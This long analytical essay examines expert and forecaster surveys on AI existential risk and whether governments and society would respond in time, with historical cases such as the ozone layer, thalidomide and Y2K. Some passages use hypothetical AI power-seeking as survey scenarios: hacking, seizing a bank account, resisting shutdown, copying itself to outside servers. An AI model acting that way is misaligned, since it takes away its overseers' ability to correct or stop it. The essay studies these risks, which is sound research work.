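| AI regulation (in-depth): the US federal government has "formally implemented at least 5" of the twelve | 36% / 50% | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 0.05% |
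| Six-month pause (quick): "enforced international agreements to stop/pause further AI capabilities research and development", for at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% | −1.48% |
| Intergovernmental body (quick): an organization that includes the US and China, has a budget of at least $20 million, promotes and verifies adherence to AI standards, and has leaders who understand existential risk in the view of alignment organizations | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% | −0.93% |
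| Warning shot (quick): an AI system causes "more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage" within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 1.64% |
| Escalating warning shots (quick): AI kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage within three days, and within three years kills at least 100,000 or does at least $10 billion | 9% / 0.2% | 37% / 23.3% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 1.01% |
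| Escalating warning shots (in-depth): the same events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.30% / 0.10% | −0.89% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people. Participants also revised their overall risk estimates during the study, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, so one person's forecasts in different rows may start from different estimates. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

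None of these questions was much of a crux for either side. The question about an intergovernmental body was the most informative for both groups, but it would give the median concerned participant only 0.71% of the most they could learn, and the median skeptic 0.03%. Both groups would learn more from finding out that people they already trust had changed their minds. Those people were other superforecasters for the skeptics (1.15%) and five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group (2.43%).

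### Who expects governments to act

The concerned group's median forecast for required testing was 80%, compared with the skeptics' 10%. The concerned group also gave higher probabilities than the skeptics to the Muehlhauser policies and an intergovernmental body. It would therefore seem to trust institutions more, if trusting them meant expecting them to pass laws.

This explains most of the negative values in the last column. The concerned group expects those policies and would be reassured by them. If the skeptics are even partly right that the policies are unlikely, the concerned group will probably be disappointed, and its risk estimates will move further from the skeptics'. On the Muehlhauser policies, replacing the concerned group's 65% probability with the skeptics' 15% would raise the concerned group's average risk estimate by about 1.4 percentage points. The groups' different expectations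 about these policies therefore slightly narrow the gap in their risk estimates.

The pattern reversed when participants had more time. On the in-depth regulation question, the skeptics' median was 50% and the concerned group's was 36%. The skeptics' two answers are hard to reconcile. In the quick format, they gave a 15% chance that at least four of Muehlhauser's ideas would be in effect, but with more time they gave a 50% chance that the government would formally implement at least five. A slightly later deadline might explain a little of the difference, but more likely many participants hadn't thought hard about the policies in the ten minutes the quick format allowed. The researchers asked about required testing only in that format, so the evidence for the most striking difference between the groups, 80% against 10%, is weak.

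The groups could also give very different forecasts for a law even if they had equal faith in government. Suppose everyone thinks the United States would require testing with 90% probability after a clear sign of danger and with 5% probability otherwise. A forecaster who sees a 6% chance of such a sign by 2030 would put the chance of the law at about 10%, and one who sees an 88% chance would put it at about 80%, matching the two groups' medians for the law. The sign would have to be milder than a disaster, since the concerned group gave the warning shot in the table only a 17% chance, but public alarm might be enough.

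James had roughly this view of how people respond. He compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when something bad happens, and said that harm from AI would therefore not by itself raise his estimate. Someone who thinks this way may be very confident that society will respond to danger but doubt that Congress will pass a law before the danger appears.

### Whether the response would be enough, or needed

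The concerned group expected the weaker measures to happen but doubted that the stronger ones would. It gave required testing an 80% chance, but its median risk estimate was the same if testing was required. An enforced international pause would cut the estimate from about 22% to 9%, but the group gave it only a 5% chance. The pattern is less consistent for the measures in between, since the group thought the in-depth regulation package was both more likely and more useful than an intergovernmental body. Still, these forecasts are consistent with a belief that governments will act but not do enough.

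Their comments fit this too. Riley wrote that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and cited nuclear proliferation and climate change as dangers that governments had recognized but not dealt with adequately. Skeptics replied that governments do care about AI and would care more as it became more powerful. James said his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried people do more to prevent a disaster. He noticed that this made him more confident than the researchers were that their work would succeed.

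On the in-depth question, regulation would lower the two groups' median estimates by similar proportions, the skeptics' by 29% (from 0.14% to 0.10%) and the concerned group's by 35% (from 27.8% to 18%). If the adequacy of policy were the main disagreement, we would expect the skeptics to think that regulation works much better than the concerned group does. The concerned group's estimate would be about 200 times the skeptics' without the regulation and 180 times with it, so learning whether the United States had adopted the policies would hardly change the disagreement.

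The skeptics' low estimates also don't seem to depend on early legislation. They put the risk near 0.1% while giving only a 10% chance that a law would require testing by 2030, so they were mostly imagining a future without such a law by that date. They may be relying on developers to test their own systems or on laws passed later, or they may think little correction will be needed before 2100.

More of the skeptics would change their minds after seeing evidence of danger. The median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1.3% after escalating warning shots, on the in-depth version, and to 1% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the skeptics would learn if the concerned group were right about how likely each event is. On the evaluator question, the median skeptic would learn about 120 times as much as they currently expect to. On the regulation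 question, the amount is about the same with either group's probability.

In these respects the skeptics look more like David, who doubts that the danger will arise, than like Ann, who relies on society to deal with it. But the questions were poorly suited to identifying someone like Ann. A skeptic whose risk estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise that estimate to 1%. Someone who already expects a law to fail also cannot become much more worried when it does. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that testing would not be required, so their risk estimate in that case could not be much above 0.11%.

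The study also asked about one event at a time, and a forecaster who relies on many safeguards may put little weight on any single one. If nineteen independent safeguards each failed 70% of the time, all of them would fail at once about 0.1% of the time. Removing one would multiply the risk by 1.4, the same ratio as between the skeptics' estimates without regulation and with it. So a forecaster whose low estimate depended entirely on course-correction could still give the skeptics' answers on regulation. Real safeguards are unlikely to be so independent, but the example shows why a better test would ask for the risk if many safeguards failed at once.

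### When a response is bad news

When participants estimated the risk if a new policy were adopted, most seem to have considered everything they could infer about the world from its adoption. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a regulation might make AI safer even though its adoption would be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for politicians to act. Someone could therefore be more worried after the regulation passed without thinking it was harmful.

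This could explain why required testing made no difference to the concerned group's median estimate. Suppose testing reduces the risk by a quarter whether AI turns out to be fairly manageable (from 12% to 9%) or alarming (from 32% to 24%). If AI is alarming in 80% of the cases where the law passes and 45% of the cases where it doesn't, the overall risk is 21% either way. A forecaster with these beliefs would think testing was very useful and still give the same answers as the concerned group's median, but a forecaster who thought testing did nothing could give those answers too.

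In the clearest example, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the most direct kind of correction, in which developers try to disable or destroy one of their own systems, voluntarily or on a regulator's orders, after it displays power-seeking behavior such as hacking or taking control of a bank account. The system had to have cost at least $10 million. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 30% if this happened and about 18% if it did not. Nine of the eleven skeptics would also be more worried if it happened, and the other two would not change their estimates. Participants apparently paid more attention to the problem itself than to the fact that people had noticed it and acted on it.

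Of the nine skeptics who answered, two would be more worried if the pause happened, two would be less worried, and five would not change their estimates. The two who would be more worried may have assumed that countries would agree to stop only after something had gone badly wrong.

Some of the published counts of participants who would become more or less worried appear to be mislabeled. In the row for the Muehlhauser policies, four of the five concerned participants who answered would be more worried if the policies came into force. This contradicts both the group's medians and the researchers' statement that the group would unanimously be less worried. The Muehlhauser label probably belongs to the row now labeled as a war between major powers, where all seven concerned participants would be less worried, which is an implausible response to a war. The labels for the intergovernmental body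 and for technology companies' share of the stock market also seem to have been swapped.

### Two answers about escalating disasters

In both formats, the researchers asked about escalating warning shots, meaning two increasingly severe AI disasters. In the quick version, the concerned group's median risk was 37% if the disasters happened and about 23% if they did not. In the in-depth version, it was 17% if they happened and still close to 23% if they did not. After an hour's thought, the typical concerned participant expected that the disasters would leave humanity safer than if neither had happened.

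This does not necessarily show that careful thought made concerned participants more optimistic about course-correction. A second disaster within three years would suggest that people had failed to fix the problem after the first, but it would also give governments an overwhelming reason to act, with about 70 years left until 2100. Some participants may also have reasoned that AI systems able to destroy humanity would not begin with attacks that alerted everyone.

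But the change involved very few people. Of the eight concerned participants who answered the quick version, six would be more worried after the disasters and two less. On the in-depth version, three would be more worried and four less. One concerned participant put the risk after the disasters at 90% and another at 6%. With views so far apart, the median can switch between more worried and less worried when two or three people change their minds or don't answer. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the reversal as a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts are robust.

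Participants may also have pictured different disasters. The thresholds cover both an attack that kills 100,000 people and one that kills nobody but does $10 billion of damage, about 6% of what Hurricane Katrina cost. A forecaster who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system resisting shutdown, while one who doesn't may imagine an expensive software failure.

The skeptics moved in the same direction both times, to a median of 0.32% in the quick version and 1.30% in the in-depth one. Even if two disasters occurred, they thought existential catastrophe very unlikely. That could reflect confidence that governments would finally act, or a belief that AI could not kill the survivors by 2100. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask how likely an adequate response was after the first disaster, and how high the risk would be without one.

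## Expert surveys of 2025 and 2026

The conditional forecasts in the 2023 study came from 22 people chosen because they disagreed with one another. Researchers have since surveyed larger and more varied groups of experts. Their questions about course-correction cover whether governments will act, how much action would help, and whether people could simply switch off a dangerous system.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

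The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a roughly monthly survey that began in June 2025. Each wave goes to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. The organizers looked for people with high standing in their fields, regardless of their views on catastrophe, so the panel is a better guide to informed opinion than the two 2023 groups.

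The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. For each of two scenarios, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

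| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a slightly lower probability than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave 12% without assuming any particular speed.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous partly because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This is a belief about course-correction, but it may not account for the whole fivefold difference, because the AI in the rapid scenario is also far more capable in 2030 and might be more dangerous however long people had to prepare.

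The forecasts for 2100 suggest that time matters to the experts. Most of them expect very capable AI this century. In the eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. (AGI here means a commercial system that beats highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.) Yet the forecast risk by 2100 is only a fifth as high in the slow scenario as in the rapid one, the same ratio as for 2050. If slow progress merely postponed the danger, the gap should have nearly closed by 2100. The experts may think that society would use the extra decades well, or they may take slow progress before 2030 as a sign that progress will stay slow for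 much longer.

The experts may have underestimated AI progress. Those in the eighth wave expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before that wave had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI continues to outpace the panel's expectations, the 10% estimate is more relevant than the 2% one.

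### Smaller disasters and government restrictions

The ninth wave also covered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about catastrophe in 2022, but they were if anything more confident than experts that AI would do serious harm.

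Some panelists combined these two views by arguing that warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. This is close to Shah's argument that smaller failures will come first and people will learn from them. How much they would learn depends on what goes wrong. The panelists most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often harm from military systems that use AI or act autonomously. If an AI error shut down a power grid and 50 people died, engineers would learn about reliability and officials would probably write rules about it, but neither group would learn much about whether a more capable system might deceive its developers.

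Experts and superforecasters also gave the same median forecast of a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system for safety reasons. Among experts, the median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the skeptics thought required safety testing was much less likely than the concerned group did. Superforecasters evidently don't always expect less of governments than experts do.

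These medians also suggest that experts do not expect governments to wait for a disaster. The median expert gives the smaller harm event a 62% chance of happening at all and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, so the overall chance by then is about 16%. Anyone who agrees with both medians, for harm and for government restriction, must think that in at least two-thirds of the cases where a government restricts a release by 2030, no such event has happened yet. But one government restricting one system would be enough to meet the condition, so a forecaster could expect this and still think the overall response would be feeble.

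The reasons panelists gave make the restriction forecast hard to read as a measure of trust. Those who expected a restriction soon pointed out that Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers that the EU's AI Act would grant from August 2026. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release. A panelist could therefore give a low probability because they trusted companies to hold back. (Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which did not count because the company had already released them.)

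### How much a response would help

A forecaster's estimate depends on whether a response will come and how much good it would do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) quantified how much good a response would do using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

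Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue what they already do and add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

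| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Across the list, the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm fell from 18 to five, and none fell below 5%. On average, the experts thought a reasonable effort would roughly halve the danger from the most serious risks. The concerned group in 2023 had a similar view of US regulation, which would have cut their median estimate by 35%.

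The difference between the scenarios shows how effective the experts think a response would be, but they did not estimate how likely a response was. Suppose two people accept the averages for misalignment, but one is 90% sure that the mitigations will happen and the other only 10% sure. Their overall estimates will be 9.8% and 16.2%. Even if one were certain that the mitigations would happen and the other certain that they would not, their estimates would differ by less than a factor of two. The estimates of the concerned and skeptic groups in 2023 differed by a factor of about 170, and a factor of two is only about an eighth of that gap on a log scale. Beliefs about course-correction could explain most of the gap only if people disagreed about how effective a response would be, or if some of them expected a much stronger response than these experts had in mind.

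Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert wrote that much of the reduction in misalignment risk would come from slowing AI progress and from governments forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. Another objected to the word "cost-effective", saying that nobody cuts costs on safety at a nuclear plant. Business as usual includes whatever companies and governments were already doing in 2025, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of existing safeguards.

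The definition of catastrophic harm is also much looser than those in most studies of existential risk. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss above $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose about $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, which could happen while society as a whole was doing well.

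The Delphi experts were probably more worried than most of their colleagues. They specialized in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and they rated the risks closest to their own work. They gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, whereas the median forecast on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Part of the difference may be that only the Delphi experts had to count harms such as the loss of democracy or privacy.

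One of the 24 risks was "governance failure", meaning that regulation and oversight do not keep pace with AI. The experts gave it about a 14% chance of leading to catastrophic harm under business as usual. This estimate comes close to measuring distrust of institutions, but it combines the chance that governance fails with the damage that would follow. Someone who considered failure almost certain but fairly harmless could give the same answer as someone who considered it unlikely but disastrous. Answers for the second scenario are even harder to interpret, because the experts had to judge how badly governance might fail while assuming that governments were making sensible efforts.

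The experts also named the groups that should be most responsible for dealing with the risks, mainly the developers of general-purpose AI and the governments and other bodies that set rules for them. In their written comments, they disagreed about who would actually act. One expected competition to push companies into releasing models that they privately believed would probably do great harm, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought a little coordination would be enough to avoid the worst accidents. For example, developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it, since none of them wants the public backlash that would follow an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. These two experts plainly disagree about course-correction, but nobody asked them for the probabilities that would show how much this disagreement affected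 their risk estimates.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked more directly for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied, mostly academics. They rated their familiarity with eight technical ideas and their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read a short text and rated the statements again.

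The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People with the first view, "AI as controllable tool", thought that future systems would have no goals or drives of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that catastrophic risk was generally overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the second view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two sides still had some common ground, since 77% of all respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned, although 43% also thought the risks were overstated.

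Experts who knew less about AI safety were generally less worried. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

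Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That is plausible for people who have given the subject little thought, but the evidence is thin. Only about 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. That correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

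The short texts in the survey changed few minds, even though one was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher concerned about alignment. Eight weeks of reading and debate also barely moved the skeptics in the 2023 study. Unfamiliarity may explain why many machine learning researchers are unconcerned, but not why well-informed skeptics remain unconvinced.

None of the nine statements measures trust in institutions. The closest is "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which 35% of respondents agreed with. Someone might agree because they think no AI system could resist, or because they trust a company to shut down a product that earns it billions of dollars. Those who agreed also tended to think that AI would have no goals of its own, so most respondents were probably thinking about whether an AI could resist.

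The absence of such a statement is slight evidence that few experts held this view. Field based the statements on 42 interviews with AI experts from a series that the researcher Vael Gates began in 2022. Field used a language model to pick out the main objections to the case for existential risk and turned the top nine into statements. If many interviewees had replied that governments would deal with the problem, one of the nine would presumably have reflected it. But in 2022 few governments were paying attention to advanced AI, so the experts may not have thought of this reply.

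### How often societal response comes up in public debate

Surveys limit people to the questions researchers thought to ask. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead analyzes what people had already argued in public, using interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between April 2018 and March 2026. These interviews often run for two or three hours. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

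Language models broke down what guests had said about the risks and effects of AI into 1,943 conclusions and their premises, including premises the guests had left unstated. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled arguments without reservation, though they checked only this first step.

Of the conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The models compared the arguments on opposite sides and looked for premises that could not both be true. They then set aside any clash that would disappear if the speakers resolved a more basic one. On average, 40% of the basic clashes were about causes, 26% about the future, 19% about present or past facts and 11% about values. Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 study also found that the two sides disagreed mainly about how the world works rather than about morality.

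These categories don't show how much of the disagreement is about society's response, because "a frightening accident would lead to strict regulation" and "training makes AI systems seek power" are both claims about causes. The individual arguments are more informative. One comparison pairs Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. Their first basic disagreement was about whether AI will improve gradually enough for developers to add safeguards as it does. They also disagreed about whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones. Finally, LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replied that an existential risk allows no second chance. Much of this is about course-correction, although neither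 man was relying on governments.

Regulation and governance was the sixth most common of the 107 topics the models identified, but it accounted for only 157 of 3,215 topic labels, or about 5%. Guests were more often pessimistic about it (65 labels) than optimistic (38). These figures cover every kind of AI risk, including job losses and misinformation.

For existential risk alone, Koçak and colleagues sorted the arguments into 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic lines of reasoning, which they grouped under five questions:

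- How quickly can decisive AI capabilities emerge?
- Can developers engineer AI's motives and keep it under control?
- Does the danger come from human misuse or from AI acting on its own?
- Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it?
- Is it too early for precautions, or are they already overdue?

Whether society would respond well comes up in some of the lines of reasoning under the questions, though none of the questions is specifically about it. Three optimistic lines of reasoning clearly depend on a good response: that developers will add safeguards as AI gradually improves, that a slow takeoff will give society time to react, and that shutdown procedures and laws will keep systems under human control. Together they cover eight of the 101 optimistic arguments in the catalog.

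The theme is much more common among pessimists. Six of their lines of reasoning depend on it, and these account for 32 of 115 arguments (28%). The most common are that technology is advancing faster than human wisdom and oversight, that safety work and governance lag behind AI's capabilities, and that people are complacent or in denial. Another reader might classify a few of these differently, but the gap between 8% and 28% is large.

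The imbalance makes sense if most optimists on the podcast doubt that the danger will arise, like David in the earlier example. Their most common argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Someone who believes this doesn't need an opinion about regulators, whereas a pessimist has to explain why nobody would step in. According to four of the optimistic arguments, society's response is itself the problem, because fear of AI could lead to harmful restrictions and distract people from more concrete concerns.

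The podcast is an imperfect sample of the debate. Many of its guests are scientists and technology executives, who may discuss technology more readily than lawmaking, and what they discussed depended partly on what Fridman asked. So a guest who never mentioned regulation might still have been counting on it.

### What no survey has asked

None of these researchers asked experts both how likely society is to respond adequately once a danger becomes clear and how high the risk would be if it did not. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has forecasts of whether a government will act, and the Delphi study has estimates of how much action would help, but these come from different people and concern different harms, so combining them would not show what any one person believes.

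If an "adequate" response means one that prevents catastrophe, the risk after an adequate response is zero by definition, so researchers would have to describe both the danger and the response. They could ask experts to suppose that a leading AI system has copied itself to outside servers and resisted attempts to delete it. The experts would then estimate the chance that, within two years, the United States and China both ban the training of more capable systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. They would also estimate the risk of existential catastrophe with and without the ban. Because some people trust companies more than governments, a second set of questions could replace the ban with voluntary measures by developers.

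The surveys also lack a question that separates the time available from the capability of the AI. Researchers could describe one system in detail and ask how dangerous it would be if it arrived in 2030 and if it arrived in 2045. An expert who gave the same answer for both dates would not expect society to make much use of the extra 15 years.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would suit questions like these because its organizers plan to keep surveying the panelists until 2028 and could see whether their answers changed after a real incident. The Forecasting Research Institute could also check its existing answers to see whether panelists who expect an early government restriction give lower or higher estimates of catastrophe than the others. Lower estimates would suggest that these panelists find the prospect of government action reassuring, and higher ones that they see it mainly as a sign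 of how dangerous AI will have become.

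## Historical warnings that were and were not acted on

Surveys show little about how much experts trust society to respond to danger, but people on both sides of the AI debate use historical examples to argue about it. Soares pointed to the pandemic, his critics pointed to the Year 2000 computer problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor cited industries that regulation had made safer. Because people can easily pick examples that suit a conclusion, it helps to ask the same questions about each one: what the warning was, who recognized it, how long people took to act, whether the action was enough, and what made the problem easy or hard to fix. Six famous cases can show which conditions helped, though not how often societies heed warnings.

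### The ozone layer and the climate

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in most refrigerators and many spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, leading to more skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed this ozone loss.

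The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, before the United States banned CFCs in nonessential sprays in 1978. Sunstein thinks people responded because skin cancer is easy to imagine and spray cans are easy to give up. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, meanwhile told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, which left open how much evidence would be enough.

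The correction then stalled. Most European governments refused to follow the American ban, and European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, cite an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. Eight years after the warning, the evidence for it also seemed to be getting weaker, although the warning turned out to be right. In 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

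In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1950s. Their monitoring program had been a candidate for budget cuts because nothing seemed to be changing. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017) questions the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its software threw out the low readings. Two years after the British report, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs or natural causes had made the hole.

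The treaty resulted from earlier diplomacy as well as the discovery of the ozone hole. Countries adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework agreement that preceded the Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before the British paper on the hole appeared. By the time the paper came out, diplomats already had a forum and years of practice. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed how people saw a technology, credits the hole with both agreements, even though the convention predates the paper.

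DuPont also had a reason to change sides. CFCs were no longer very profitable, and the environmental manager of its CFC division believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent them. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal, but DuPont was well placed to make them if governments created the market. Customers could afford the increase because CFCs were only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If CFCs made up 1% of the price, for instance, a tenfold increase in their cost would add 9%. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how chemical companies that had opposed a treaty were soon racing to sell the replacements.

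The 1987 treaty required only a 50% cut in CFC production, which would not have been enough. According to NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere and oceans, countries agreed in 1990 to phase out the most damaging chemicals and in 1992 to do so sooner, by 1996 in developed countries. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) gives about 2066 as the expected recovery date for Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that other emissions and space debris could delay global recovery by up to a decade. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) reports that it would have been even larger without the cuts.

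Climate change looks similar to ozone depletion in that it is also caused by long-lived gases that many countries release, and no country can solve it alone. Governments were not unusually slow to recognize it either. They set up an international panel of climate scientists in 1988 and agreed on the Kyoto Protocol nine years later, while the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about ozone. But Kyoto achieved less than Montreal. The United States never ratified it, and worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990.

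Sunstein argues that the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol because it expected to gain from the first and lose from the second. Government analysts estimated that ozone loss would cause over five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, and preventing them was cheap enough that the country would have benefited from acting alone. Influential studies of Kyoto concluded that it would cost the country far more than it gained. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that a country that cuts greenhouse gases pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others.

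Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, doubts that cost-benefit analysis can meaningfully apply to climate change, and stresses that far more activities cause it than cause ozone depletion. Other critics think Sunstein oversimplifies the ozone story. The cost estimates helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration, but by then the public was alarmed and DuPont had changed its position. Still, Magraw's point about the range of activities partly supports Sunstein, because replacing a few chemicals costs much less than replacing most of the world's energy supply.

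### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it within two weeks. By then it had harmed roughly 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy.

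The United States mostly escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused since 1960 to approve the drug because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. The law allowed a company to start selling a drug if the agency did not object within a fixed period, so she had to keep objecting. Officials counted 17 affected births in the United States, some to women who had obtained the drug abroad.

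Thalidomide was a near miss for Americans, who could see from other countries what they had avoided. Congress responded less than a year after Lenz's warning. The law, which President Kennedy signed in October 1962, required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

The law passed quickly because much of it had already been drafted. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Kefauver used the scandal over thalidomide's safety to pass rules about effectiveness, which went well beyond the problem that had caused the outrage. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under a 1938 law that Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people.

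Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests preparing agreements in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly after an AI crisis. It cites an amendment to the ozone treaty covering another group of chemicals, which American officials had fully drafted years before countries were ready to agree to it in 2016.

A disaster doesn't guarantee a quick law. West Germany, where thalidomide did the most harm, did not pass a comprehensive drug law until 1976. Yet the problem was comparatively easy to deal with, because the injuries were visible at birth, one product had caused them, and doctors could prescribe other sedatives.

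### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a computer operator for IBM in Canada, realized this in 1978. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, he recalls that when he told his boss, his boss told him to relax because the problem was 22 years away and somebody would fix it by then.

De Jager drew wider attention to the Y2K problem with a 1993 magazine article, and in 1998 President Clinton set up a council to oversee repairs. According to Michigan Public (2024), the administration called the work probably "the single largest technology management challenge in history". The boss's prediction came true, but partly because de Jager had kept warning people about the problem.

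Companies needed a good deal of pushing to fix the Y2K bug. Sumana Harihareswara (2019), who runs a software consultancy, lists pressure from journalists, regulators and industry groups, including experts who warned companies that they could face lawsuits. People inside a company also had to believe that its computer department wasn't exaggerating the threat to gain influence. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on fixing the bug.

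Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and planes, power grids and banks kept working. The United States did temporarily lose the ability to process information from some spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, later turned out to have miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

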